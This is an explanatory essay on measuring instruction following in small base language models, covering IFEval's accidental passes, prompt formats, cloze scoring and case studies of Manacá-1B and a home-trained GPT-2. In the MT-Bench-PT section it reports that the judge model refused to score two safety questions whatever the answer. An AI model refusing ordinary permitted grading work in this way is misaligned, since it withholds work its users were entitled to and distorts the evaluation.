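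One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. The scoring program checks only the length, so an answer within the limit passes even if it names the wrong person.

A base model might continue with a similar question about the first ski lift, then another about the first swimming pool. Whether this output passes the word-limit check depends mostly on when the text ends. Base models typically keep generating until they reach the maximum length, according to *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, a model that the harness stops after 512 tokens will have written about 390 words and will pass. If the harness allows 2,048 tokens, the model will write about 1,600 words and fail. Neither result shows whether the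 model can keep to a word limit.

Kotichitturu's model card, *SLM-125M*, gives real examples of such failures from a base model with 126 million parameters. The model was trained for about $35 on US case law, company filings and educational web pages, with a pre-training budget of 6.1 billion tokens, or 49 per parameter. When asked "What is the minimum net worth?", it repeats the question and adds a long row of question marks. When a prompt asks it to answer a question about the main legal issue correctly and concisely, it writes "Answer correctly and concisely" again and again.

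The loops come partly from greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, another repetition is usually the most probable continuation. Kotichitturu therefore recommends sampling from the likely tokens. Benchmarks often use greedy decoding because it makes results easier to reproduce, so they may test a small base model with the setting that makes it loop most.

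A chat template can make matters worse. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. Kotichitturu's vocabulary includes markers for conversation turns, so that later fine-tuning wouldn't require a larger vocabulary, but these markers never occur in the pre-training text. According to the model card, their vectors are untrained and a prompt in chat format produces noise. (The model uses the same vectors to score possible next tokens, so pre-training probably did lower the markers' scores, but it didn't train the model on what should follow them.) If a template also ends each turn with a token that never occurs in the pre-training text, the model is very unlikely to produce that token and stop.

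Kotichitturu also fine-tuned the same weights in two ways. One version follows instructions but invents facts. The other answers from a passage in the prompt. It refuses 96.7% of the time when the passage lacks the answer, but it reports the right figure only 37% of the time. So the base model's question marks were a poor guide to how well these weights could respond after SFT, although SFT did not make the content reliable.

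### One score, three unknowns

Let r be the probability that a model responds to a prompt as a request, s the probability that such a response passes, and a the probability that any other continuation passes by accident. Then

score = r·s + (1 − r)·a

Two models with very different problems can get the same score, as these invented numbers show:

| | r | s | a | Score | Score if SFT raises only r, to 0.95 |
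|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 20% | 63% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.205 | 0.15 | 20% | 20% |

Model A can follow most of the rules but rarely treats the prompt as a request, so light SFT should help a lot. Model B already responds to requests but can't follow the rules. It may need more pre-training, more parameters or training on such rules. A developer who sees only the 20% score can't tell which model they have.

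Nor does a score above zero show that a model follows instructions. Suppose a base model responded to IFEval prompts in the two ways that Kotichitturu describes:

| Instruction | Repeated question, then question marks | One sentence repeated until the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Use no commas | Pass | Pass |
| Write fewer than 487 words | Pass | Depends on the cut-off |
| Write at least 300 words | Fail | Depends on the cut-off |
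| Repeat the request before answering | Pass, if the program checks only the repetition | Fail |
| Write the whole response in JSON | Fail | Fail |
| End with a given phrase | Fail | Fail |

The row about repeating the request is the oddest, because the model passes by repeating the request, which is the behavior that makes it useless. Accidental passes may also explain part of the 26.6% that a copy of Olmo 3 7B with random parameters scored after adaptation.

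A developer can estimate what share of passes is accidental by deleting the checkable instructions from the prompts and running the same checks on the new outputs. If a base model passes 20% of prompts with the instructions and 18% without them, the instructions account for about 2 points. With 541 prompts, the standard error of that difference is roughly 2.4 points if the two sets of results are independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

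*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses a stricter scoring rule that gives zero to any response that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many instructions it satisfies. This removes most undeserved passes and brings the value of a close to zero. The r·s term remains, so a low score could still mean either that the model doesn't respond or that it responds badly.

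Another option is to require success on many versions of a prompt. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote ten related versions of each IFEval prompt, with different wording, an extra instruction, or a changed task or number. A model succeeds only if it passes all ten. GPT-5, which scored 95.9% on the original benchmark, lost 18.3% of its score, and the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B lost 61.8%. In an earlier trial with Qwen3-8B, merely raising a word limit from 600 to 610 could make many responses fail. A single IFEval score therefore overstates the reliability of small post-trained models too. The stricter test removes many lucky passes but not all of them, since a row of question marks still satisfies an instruction to avoid commas, however it is worded.

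### When the raw score is still useful

Someone who downloads a base model and types in a request will get the question marks, and a low IFEval score is a fair warning of that. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend testing a model as it is to find out whether it is ready to use. But the score doesn't explain why the model fails, and if it includes accidental passes, it overstates how well the model follows instructions.

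A base model's score is also a legitimate "before" measurement. Calculating the effect of post-training in the grid of four models described earlier requires scores for both base models, but the result depends heavily on how one prompts them.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how much the prompt format can matter in mathematics. They gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the same problems in several formats and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using one of two templates or none. With suitable training questions, it reached about 40% in all three cases.

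| Format for the base model | Score before reinforcement learning | Apparent gain if the final score is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Template from DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | 32 points |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 20 points |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 24.2% | 16 points |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 7 points |

Reinforcement learning seems to add 32 points when the baseline uses the DeepSeek template, but removing the template would have added 25 of them without any training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroys an ability that training then rebuilds.

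An unsuitable template could inflate the IFEval gain in the same way. The closest comparison so far for a small model is SmolLM3's 21-point gain, which is the difference between the best scores found after adapting both versions. The gap between the raw models may well have been larger.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

Many recent base models have seen instructions with answers during pre-training, which weakens the case against testing them on IFEval. Liu and colleagues gave base models 500 mathematics questions with and without a template. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each output as an attempt to answer the question or a continuation of the text, regardless of its quality. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer 100% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate. Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with a template.

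The Qwen2.5-Math models also solved more problems without a template. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 38.2% with the question alone and 23.8% with four solved examples. With the DeepSeek template it scored 0.0%. Qwen's developers had used question-answer pairs from chat data in pre-training. Their training text isn't public, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer, which would make the bare question the most familiar format.

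The share of outputs that try to answer estimates r in the formula. If it is close to 1, a low IFEval score mostly reflects s, and the benchmark is about as informative as it would be for a post-trained model. But such a model isn't a clean example of a model without alignment training. The same is true of the Index SLM run with 7% instruction data and of the SYNTH models, which learn to answer questions during pre-training. A developer who compares one of these with a model trained only on ordinary text may attribute a difference to size or training budget when it came from a small share of the data.

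A developer can easily measure r by sending the base model a few hundred prompts and counting the outputs that attempt an answer. Repeating this with two or three templates, and once without a template, would also show which format to use for the "before" score.

### Solved examples and the probability of answers

Few-shot prompts are the simplest way to show a base model what to do. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, uses five hand-picked examples for each task. It balances the correct answers across the examples, because a model given four questions with the answer A and one with the answer B may become more likely to answer A.

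Few-shot prompting works less well for IFEval. Five examples with 200-word responses would take about 1,300 tokens, and Kotichitturu's model can process only 1,024 at a time. Examples that show a particular rule also let the model copy the pattern without using the instruction. And as the Qwen results show, base models don't always perform best with few-shot prompts.

A base model doesn't have to write anything to answer multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues compare two ways of asking what the Earth's core is mostly made of. One lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz with the letters A to D and checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. The other, called the cloze format, leaves out the list, puts each answer after the question in turn and compares the answers' probabilities.

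Raw probabilities favour short or common phrases, so the cloze format usually needs a correction. One option is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. Another compares the answer's probability with and without the question:

score(answer) = ln [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | no question) ]

Suppose "bathtub" has a probability of 1% after a question and 0.1% without it, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.2% and 0.001%. The question makes "bathtub" 10 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely, so the rarer phrase gets the higher corrected score.

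Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the weakest eight scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter, but above chance in the cloze format, which uses the text of each answer instead. Strong models did better with letters. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with them and 69.0% without. Under the OLMES standard, every model is therefore tested both ways and the higher score is reported. Ai2 based the evaluation of its Olmo and Tulu models on this standard, according to its *olmo-eval*.

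Which format a model can handle may depend on its training as well as its size. One version of OLMo 7B began to handle MMLU's answer letters only after about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score had been improving before that. TinyBrainBot-303M was trained on 4.7 billion tokens, about a hundredth as many. If the MMLU score on its model card is based on answer letters, as in most evaluations, a score close to guessing doesn't show that the model knows nothing about the subjects. The cloze format would be a better test.

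However, no single format is enough. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* followed facts that a model had learned to retrieve in one format and checked whether it could retrieve them in others by the expected point in training. The model succeeded in 72.3% of cases for multiple choice but only 31.9% for sentence completion. Guessing helps in multiple choice, but the gap suggests that a completion test alone could miss facts that the model can retrieve in other formats. The cloze format also can't handle options such as "none of the above" and doesn't test whether a model can write a response and stop.

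A similar comparison could test whether an instruction has any effect on a base model. Take a request x, an instruction i to avoid commas, a response c that complies and a similar response v that doesn't. Then calculate

effect = ln [ P(c | x, i) / P(v | x, i) ] − ln [ P(c | x) / P(v | x) ]

A positive value means that the instruction made the compliant response relatively more probable. Subtracting the second term removes any general preference for text without commas, which causes many accidental passes on IFEval. The test doesn't require the model to stop, or even to begin an answer, so it can detect a response to instructions long before the model is usable. For the same reason, a good result doesn't guarantee that the model would follow the instruction when writing freely.

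### Bits per byte

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, which is what a base model learns to do. It is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −(Σ log₂ pᵢ) / (number of bytes)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. Kotichitturu reports a perplexity of 9.51, which corresponds to 3.25 bits per token. If its tokens average 4 bytes, that is 0.81 bits per byte. A model with a perplexity of 13.5 looks worse, but if its tokens average 5 bytes, it needs only 0.75 bits per byte.

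Zhang and colleagues tested whether this measure predicts how well a model does after fine-tuning. They collected text published in 2025 on Wikipedia, StackExchange and a scientific preprint server, so that none of the models could have trained on it. They used Kendall's τ to compare the models' rankings on this text with their rankings on 24 benchmarks after fine-tuning. τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For base models, τ averaged 0.78, meaning about 89% of pairs kept their order. For models that had already been instruction-tuned, it was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making predictions of ordinary text worse.

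*Signal and Noise*, which draws on results from 465 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters, also recommends using measures such as perplexity instead of accuracy because they make evaluations more reliable.

Bits per byte can rank base models, but it doesn't measure what they can do. The score also depends on the text used, so a model trained mostly on court decisions and company filings will look better on legal text than on Wikipedia. And the ranking can fail after very large amounts of pre-training, where OLMo 1B kept improving as a base model while its fine-tuned version got worse.

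### The same fine-tuning for every model

The most thorough way to compare models fairly is to fine-tune them all on the same data before testing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They suspected that newer models scored well partly because their pre-training text contained more material resembling the benchmarks, such as instructions and multiple-choice questions. This differs from cheating because the text need not include the test questions.

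They separated this effect from the effect of computation by fitting

accuracy = g + α · max(0, log C − c₀) + θ · new

Here g is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computation used in pre-training, and c₀ is the point at which scores begin to rise. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. The fine-tuning data had about 100,000 examples from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 for mathematics.

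| Test | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge with letters | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag with letters | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the gaps after fine-tuning was statistically significant. On MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the gap also almost disappeared without fine-tuning when the questions were in cloze format. Newer models were therefore mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and there was little sign that they knew more for the same amount of computation.

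To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the gap. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Without fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pre-training. Fine-tuning on 64,000 task examples lowered this threshold to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used to pre-train Pythia 410M. By the 6ND estimate, TinyBrainBot-303M used 8.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a seventieth of the lower threshold. Even after the same fine-tuning, it would probably still score close to guessing on MMLU with letter answers, which points to too little pre-training, too few parameters or both. However, the threshold comes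 from a fit to other models and would fall further with more examples.

Zhang and colleagues extended the method, which they call train-before-test, to 61 models and the 24 benchmarks mentioned above. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from a τ of 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single factor then explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with pre-training compute. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, now ranks models this way.

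Fine-tuning models equally before testing them removes differences in preparation, but it also hides the raw scores, which matter to anyone who wants to use a model as it is. With up to 50,000 examples per benchmark, as in Zhang's study, fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as bring out an existing one, particularly in a model pre-trained on only a few billion tokens. The method therefore shows which model will be best after training, but can't by itself establish what each one could do before.

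For instruction following, the evidence is also indirect. Zhang and colleagues used only two benchmarks in which the model writes its answer, partly because such tests are too hard for the smallest models. Neither was IFEval, which has no training set. Wang and Heckel got a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks without training data, but their method rewards the model's most common answer, and most IFEval prompts have many acceptable responses.

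A developer could still apply the idea to IFEval by writing training prompts for 15 of the 25 kinds of instruction, fine-tuning each checkpoint in the same way, and testing on the other 10 kinds. If a model reliably answered the requests but still ignored the reserved instructions, a lack of practice in responding would no longer plausibly explain the failure. To exclude accidental passes, the developer would also have to run the same checks on responses to prompts without the instructions.

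## Two attempts to find the cause in real small models

In 2026, two projects published enough results for outsiders to check a diagnosis with these methods. A Brazilian research institute blamed its model's weak general ability on too little pre-training, but didn't test this by training the model for longer. A programmer working at home doubled his model's pre-training tokens but couldn't tell whether that had helped.

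### Manacá-1B and the cause its developers name

Manacá-1B is a Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters from Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. According to its model card, *Manacá-1B (base)*, it trained on 41.9 billion tokens, in two passes over a collection that is 73% web pages, 24% legal and legislative text and 3% Wikipedia. That is 24 tokens per parameter, slightly above the 20-to-1 rule. The listed sources include no code. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, converts every letter to lower case, so neither the model's input nor its output contains capitals.

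Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe post-training the model with SFT on 291,223 examples, then a much shorter round that taught it to refuse harmful requests. They compared the result with four other Portuguese models. The strongest had about 849 times as much pre-training compute, a difference that in their view "by itself, explains the greater general capability". The paper on the base model, *Manacá-1B* (2026), had already attributed a gap in reasoning to the token budget. Both papers rely on comparisons with other people's models, because nobody trained Manacá on more tokens.

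### Five wrong answers and three unfamiliar templates

Menezes and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt could bring out missing facts. They asked checkpoints from the SFT run about topics such as the founding of the football club Flamengo, Fermat's theorem and the planets of the solar system. Five versions of the prompt, including one that asked for precision and one with two solved examples, produced five different wrong answers. The researchers conclude that rewording an instruction doesn't recover missing knowledge.

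The evidence for this is thin. None of their prompt tests had more than six questions, and five independent failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. All five versions used the same instruction format. Nobody gave the base model the start of a sentence to complete, or sampled many answers to the same question, so these errors could be either encoding or recall failures.

It would be strange if this model had not stored a list of the planets. Even if such a list appeared only once per 10 million tokens, the model would have been trained on it about 4,000 times, and at 2 bits per parameter it has room for 3.4 billion bits of facts. The software settings may have contributed to the error. Menezes and colleagues penalised every token that had already appeared and banned any repeated sequence of three tokens. By default, Hugging Face's widely used software also counts tokens in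 the prompt when it applies both rules. This makes the model less likely to repeat words from the question or to use more than one comma in a list. Testing this by asking the same questions without the penalties would take a few minutes.

In another test they told the model to say so if it wasn't sure. It never did in four attempts, and gave a new wrong answer each time. For instance, it changed its answer for the year Flamengo was founded from 1924 to 1985 (the club dates from 1895). Menezes and colleagues infer that the model can't recognise gaps in its own knowledge. But it may just have had too little practice in admitting them, since Becker and colleagues got a 4-billion-parameter model to decline to answer far more often by changing its SFT data. The penalty may have interfered here too, because the instruction contained the words the model needed to express doubt.

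The clearest result came from changing the chat template. The model's SFT examples all used a Portuguese version of the Alpaca format, which puts plain headings before the instruction and the response. Menezes and colleagues asked four questions in three variants of that format and in three formats that were not in the model's training data. They measured "confidence", the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, which shows how familiar the text is but not whether it is true. Confidence was 0.656 with the Alpaca variants and 0.347 with the unfamiliar formats.

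The answers also went completely off topic. In one unfamiliar format, a question about photosynthesis led to a description of a photo of a plant, and a question about Brazil's states led to a list of computer parts. In another, the question about Flamengo produced an invented thread from a fan forum. A benchmark that used one of these formats would have made the model look ignorant or disobedient, although the model could at least stay on topic when prompted in its own format.

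It is less clear why the model is so fragile. The cause could be too little pre-training, since Sun and Dredze's early checkpoints also did well only with familiar prompts after fine-tuning. It could also be an SFT set with only one template. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on two templates would help to separate these explanations, especially if the copy also did well with a third template.

### Does compute explain the gap?

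For their main comparison, Menezes and colleagues used each model's own template where it had one. A limit of 512 tokens had cut off up to 32% of responses, so they doubled the limit and generated all the responses again. The table lists the final Manacá model and its four rivals in order of pre-training compute. ENEM is Brazil's university entrance exam. IFEval-PT is a Portuguese test in the style of IFEval, scored here by the strict prompt-level rule. In MT-Bench-PT, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10.

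| Model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Compute (Manacá = 1) | ENEM | IFEval-PT | MT-Bench-PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeenyTinyLlama | 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 0.06 | 19.4% | 8.3% | 1.71 |
| Manacá-1B | 1.7 billion | 42 billion | 1 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 2.67 |
| Tucano-1b1 | 1.1 billion | 252 billion | 3.8 | 20.1% | 11.1% | 2.06 |
| Tucano-2b4 | 2.4 billion | 514 billion | 17 | 20.8% | 13.9% | 2.48 |
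| Tucano2-qwen | 1.5 billion | 36 trillion | 849 | 65.8% | 41.7% | 4.12 |

The exam results fit the compute explanation well. The first four models score at the level of guessing, which is 20% because ENEM questions have five options. Only Tucano2-qwen, with 3.7 × 10²³ operations, exceeds the roughly 10²² at which the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo's study began to beat guessing on MMLU. Manacá used 4.3 × 10²⁰ and Tucano-2b4 used 7.5 × 10²¹.

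But exam scores can't rank four models that are all guessing. *Tucano*, the project page for the Tucano models, reports the same problem. Scores on many Portuguese benchmarks hardly correlate with the number of training tokens. The later post *Building Tucano 2* describes a set of harder tests that separates models only after more than a trillion training tokens. Tests that compare the probabilities of whole answers are more sensitive. On a Portuguese HellaSwag, the Manacá base model scored 41.6% and Tucano-2b4 scored 48.6%, as expected from the larger model with the larger training budget. But Manacá scored higher than both older Tucano models at predicting the last word of a passage.

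Instruction following fits the explanation badly. Tucano-2b4 had 17 times Manacá's compute but scored lower on IFEval-PT. The other four models rank in order of compute, so only Manacá is out of place. However, all the scores are multiples of 1/36, so the test probably had just 36 prompts, of which Manacá passed eight and Tucano-2b4 five. The standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points, slightly more than the difference. The result shows only that 17 times the compute brought no visible advantage, not that Manacá is better at following instructions. The two models also went through different post-training, which could have hidden an advantage from the extra compute.

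Manacá's lead over Tucano-2b4 on MT-Bench-PT is misleading for another reason. The test has six questions in each of nine categories, one of which is safety, for which the final model had special training. The judge refused to score two of the safety questions, whatever the answer, so only four counted. Without that category, Manacá's average falls to about 2.1, while Tucano-2b4's is between 2.3 and 2.6, which agrees with the compute explanation.

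Tucano2-qwen's lead is large, but compute is only one of its advantages. It started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Alibaba's multilingual model, and had continued pre-training on 105 billion tokens. On MT-Bench-PT it scored 5.17 in both mathematics and code, and no other model scored above 1.33 in either. More compute would help in those categories, but so would training text that contains code, and Manacá's named sources have none. In the humanities, Tucano2-qwen scored 2.50, below Manacá at 4.67 and Tucano-2b4 at 4.83. That may be luck, since each category has six questions, but it is not what we would expect if compute were the only difference.

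Post-training also differed, but it overlapped. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) built one dataset for SFT and another for preference training, to cover skills such as coding and tool use. Manacá's developers took many of their SFT examples from that SFT dataset. This overlap makes pre-training a more likely source of the gap, but it doesn't show whether the amount of text or its content made the difference.

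### Six kinds of instruction that four rivals and Manacá share or miss

On at least six kinds of instruction in IFEval-PT, every model except Tucano2-qwen scored zero. These instructions included starting with a given phrase, ending with a given phrase, and writing an exact number of bullet points, numbered items or paragraphs. Menezes and colleagues suspect that Manacá lacked synthetic examples designed to teach such formats. That would be a different cause from too little compute, and it would cost less to fix.

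The zeros are fairly weak evidence. The test seems to contain about 50 instructions spread over more than 20 kinds, so a zero may mean only one or two failures. One of the six kinds requires words in capitals, which Manacá can't write because of its tokenizer. For the same reason, it passes any instruction to write entirely in lower case without having to understand it. More pre-training or SFT wouldn't change either result.

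More general SFT doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Manacá-1B-Instruct* reports that the first generation of the model, trained from the same base on about 141,000 examples, scored 22.2% on IFEval-PT after SFT. With roughly twice as many examples, the second generation scored 27.8% before its safety training, a gain of two prompts out of 36. To test the missing-format explanation, the developers could add a few thousand examples of lists and fixed openings, then check whether the model also improves on formats missing from those examples.

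Safety training on about 3,500 well-chosen examples, 1,539 of them refusals, raised the share of harmful requests this base model refused from between 1% and 3% to 97.2%. Its ENEM accuracy moved only from 19.4% to 20.1%, which is still the level of guessing. Pre-training on 42 billion tokens was therefore enough for the model to learn a new way of responding from a small amount of post-training.

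Menezes and colleagues got there only after three failures with DPO, the method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. DPO software reports a margin, which measures how far training has shifted the balance towards the preferred response:

margin = β · (change in ln [ P(preferred) / P(rejected) ])

In one attempt, β was 0.1 and the margin reached 1.03, so the log of the ratio of refusal to compliance probabilities rose by 10.3, making refusals about 30,000 times as likely relative to compliant answers. The model still refused none of 16 harmful requests. This could happen if the compliant answer started out a million times as likely as the refusal, because it would still be about 33 times as likely after training. Someone who stopped here might have concluded that the model had too little pre-training to learn to refuse.

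### A home-made GPT-2 with a better loss and worse answers

The second project concerns a much smaller model. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, Thomas (2026) describes a GPT-2-style model with 163 million parameters, which he trained in 37 hours on 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. Its loss on held-out FineWeb text was 3.419, better than the 3.500 of GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI trained in 2019. But OpenAI's model followed instructions better after fine-tuning. In the series *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas tries to find out why.

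His test resembles the train-before-test method. He fine-tunes each model on the same sample of Alpaca instructions until its validation loss starts to rise. Each model then answers 110 new instructions. For each instruction, GPT-5.5 receives all the models' answers together and marks each one out of 100.

Validation loss rose after two passes over the fine-tuning data for OpenAI's model, and after three to seven for Thomas's models. He had already tested whether this difference mattered in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l*, where he gave every model four passes and then seven. GPT-2 small scored 25.7 and 24.9, while the best of the models he had trained by then scored 15.1 and 16.9. The length of fine-tuning therefore doesn't explain the gap.

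Thomas thought more pre-training was the most plausible explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019), or about 10 billion tokens at 4 bytes each. The number of passes over that text is uncertain. Thomas estimates 42, which would total about 420 billion tokens, while the model card for *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, another home-trained model, gives a total of about 100 billion.

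He decided to double the number of training tokens in two separate runs, one using 6.4 billion different tokens and the other making two passes over the original 3.2 billion. He wrote down his predictions beforehand. He was 90% sure that both models would have a lower test loss than his earlier ones, and 70% sure that fresh text would work better than repeated text. He also gave a 70% chance that both would beat his earlier models at following instructions, and a 90% chance that they would still lose to GPT-2 small.

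The judge marked the same answers twice. Thomas reports these results:

| Model | Test loss | Score, first marking | Score, second marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 billion tokens | 3.419 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| 6.4 billion different tokens | 3.325 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| 3.2 billion tokens, two passes | 3.326 | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| 3.2 billion tokens, slightly different design | 3.420 | 20.3 | 21.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 3.500 | 25.7 | – |

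The loss fell as Thomas had predicted. The instruction scores rose by about one point, and the two longer-trained models swapped ranks in the second marking. Both scored lower than an earlier model with half their budget. That model differs from the one in the first row mainly in lacking one set of parameters in its attention layers. Thomas calls the improvement "almost certainly in the noise" and the experiment inconclusive.

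### How much noise there is

With 110 questions, replacing one worthless answer with a fully correct one adds 0.9 points to the average, so the gain of 1.2 points in the first marking could come from little more than a single question. By Thomas's rule of thumb, variation in the judge's marking alone can move a score by a point or two.

Differences between training runs are larger still. Two of Thomas's earlier models started from the same random parameters and used the same text and settings, but ran on different hardware. Their test losses were 3.54 and 3.58, and their average instruction scores were 18.7 and 11.9. A second such pair differed by almost 4 points. With this much scatter, measuring a one-point effect of doubling the tokens would take dozens of training runs at each budget. Even the score of OpenAI's model, whose pre-trained weights are fixed, rose from 19.0 to 24.9 when Thomas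 fine-tuned it again and collected new answers.

The scoring code also contained a mistake, which ChatGPT pointed out when Thomas asked it to check a draft. The program was supposed to go back to the parameters from before the validation loss rose, but it had stored a reference to the model's current parameters instead of a copy, so it always tested the model one pass too late. Thomas fixed this and made the program use the whole validation set. One model's score rose from 14.7 to 20.7, another's fell from 13.7 to 8.9, and GPT-2 small stayed at about 26. He suspects that a wrong setting in the earlier test contributed to the increase. Correcting the test changed some scores several times as much as doubling the pre-training budget would.

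GPT-2 small's lead is much harder to dismiss as noise, since it beat all 16 of Thomas's models in the latest comparison. But the small gain from extra tokens doesn't rule out the pre-training budget as the cause. Going from 3.2 billion tokens to 100 billion takes about five doublings, and going to 420 billion takes about seven. If each doubling added 1.2 points, the total gain would be 6 to 8.5 points, enough to explain most or all of the 8.1-point gap. If each added 0.15 points, as the run on fresh text did in the second marking, the total would be about 1 point. There is no particular reason to expect equal gains from every doubling, and the experiment is too noisy to distinguish these possibilities.

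### Which explanations survive

The five rival explanations from the beginning fare differently in the two cases:

| Explanation | Manacá-1B | Thomas's models, compared with GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tokens | Fits the exam scores, but nobody varied the tokens | Doubling them leaves most of the gap; 30 or 130 times as many might close it |
| Too few parameters | Can't explain the gap to Tucano2-qwen, which is slightly smaller | Can't explain the gap, because GPT-2 small is smaller |
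| Wrong data mixture | Possible, above all for code | Possible, because the training texts differ |
| Missing post-training | Ruled out as such, though format examples may be missing | Ruled out, because all the models had the same fine-tuning |
| Faulty measurement | Possible for the factual questions and IFEval-PT | The gap remained after Thomas fixed the bug |

In Thomas's case, the data mixture deserves more attention than it has had. OpenAI collected its text from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, a crude form of human selection. Thomas's models suggest that selection matters. He trained one on ordinary FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, its most educational pages. The second had a worse test loss, 4.17 against 3.94, but scored 2 to 9 points higher on instruction following every time. These are single runs, though, and the gap between his twin models shows how much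 two runs can differ by chance. Training the FineWeb-Edu model on twice as many tokens brought no consistent gain.

Thomas points out that the comparison of losses also favours his models, because the test text came from the same collection as their training text. *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, which trained on 7.3 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, shows a similar pattern. It had a lower loss than GPT-2 small on that collection (3.08 against 3.29), but it scored lower on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage (23% against 33%).

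Thomas also suspected that OpenAI's advantage came from dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. One of his models used dropout in pre-training and scored 16.7, compared with 20.3 for its counterpart without it. This result doesn't support his suspicion, although it too comes from a single run.

A more direct test would keep the budget at 3.2 billion tokens and change only the text. OpenAI never released its collection, but OpenWebText is a public imitation that also gathers pages from upvoted Reddit links. Thomas could train three or four models on it, at about 37 hours each, and as many on FineWeb, with different random seeds. He could also score factual questions separately from tasks such as rewriting a sentence. If the OpenWebText models did better only on factual questions, that would suggest the difference comes from what the text contains, while if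 they did better on both, that would suggest the text also makes instruction following easier to learn.

The missing comparison for Manacá needs no new pre-training. Manacá's web pages are a sample of GigaVerbo, the Tucano developers' collection, and the base version of Tucano-1b1 has already trained on six times as many tokens as Manacá. Menezes and colleagues could apply their own SFT to that model and run the same tests with a few hundred prompts instead of 36. Tucano-1b1 is smaller than Manacá, so if it scored higher, size couldn't be the reason. Manacá's legal text and lower-case tokenizer would still differ, but this comparison would be much closer to a test of the pre-training budget than one with a model built on Qwen.
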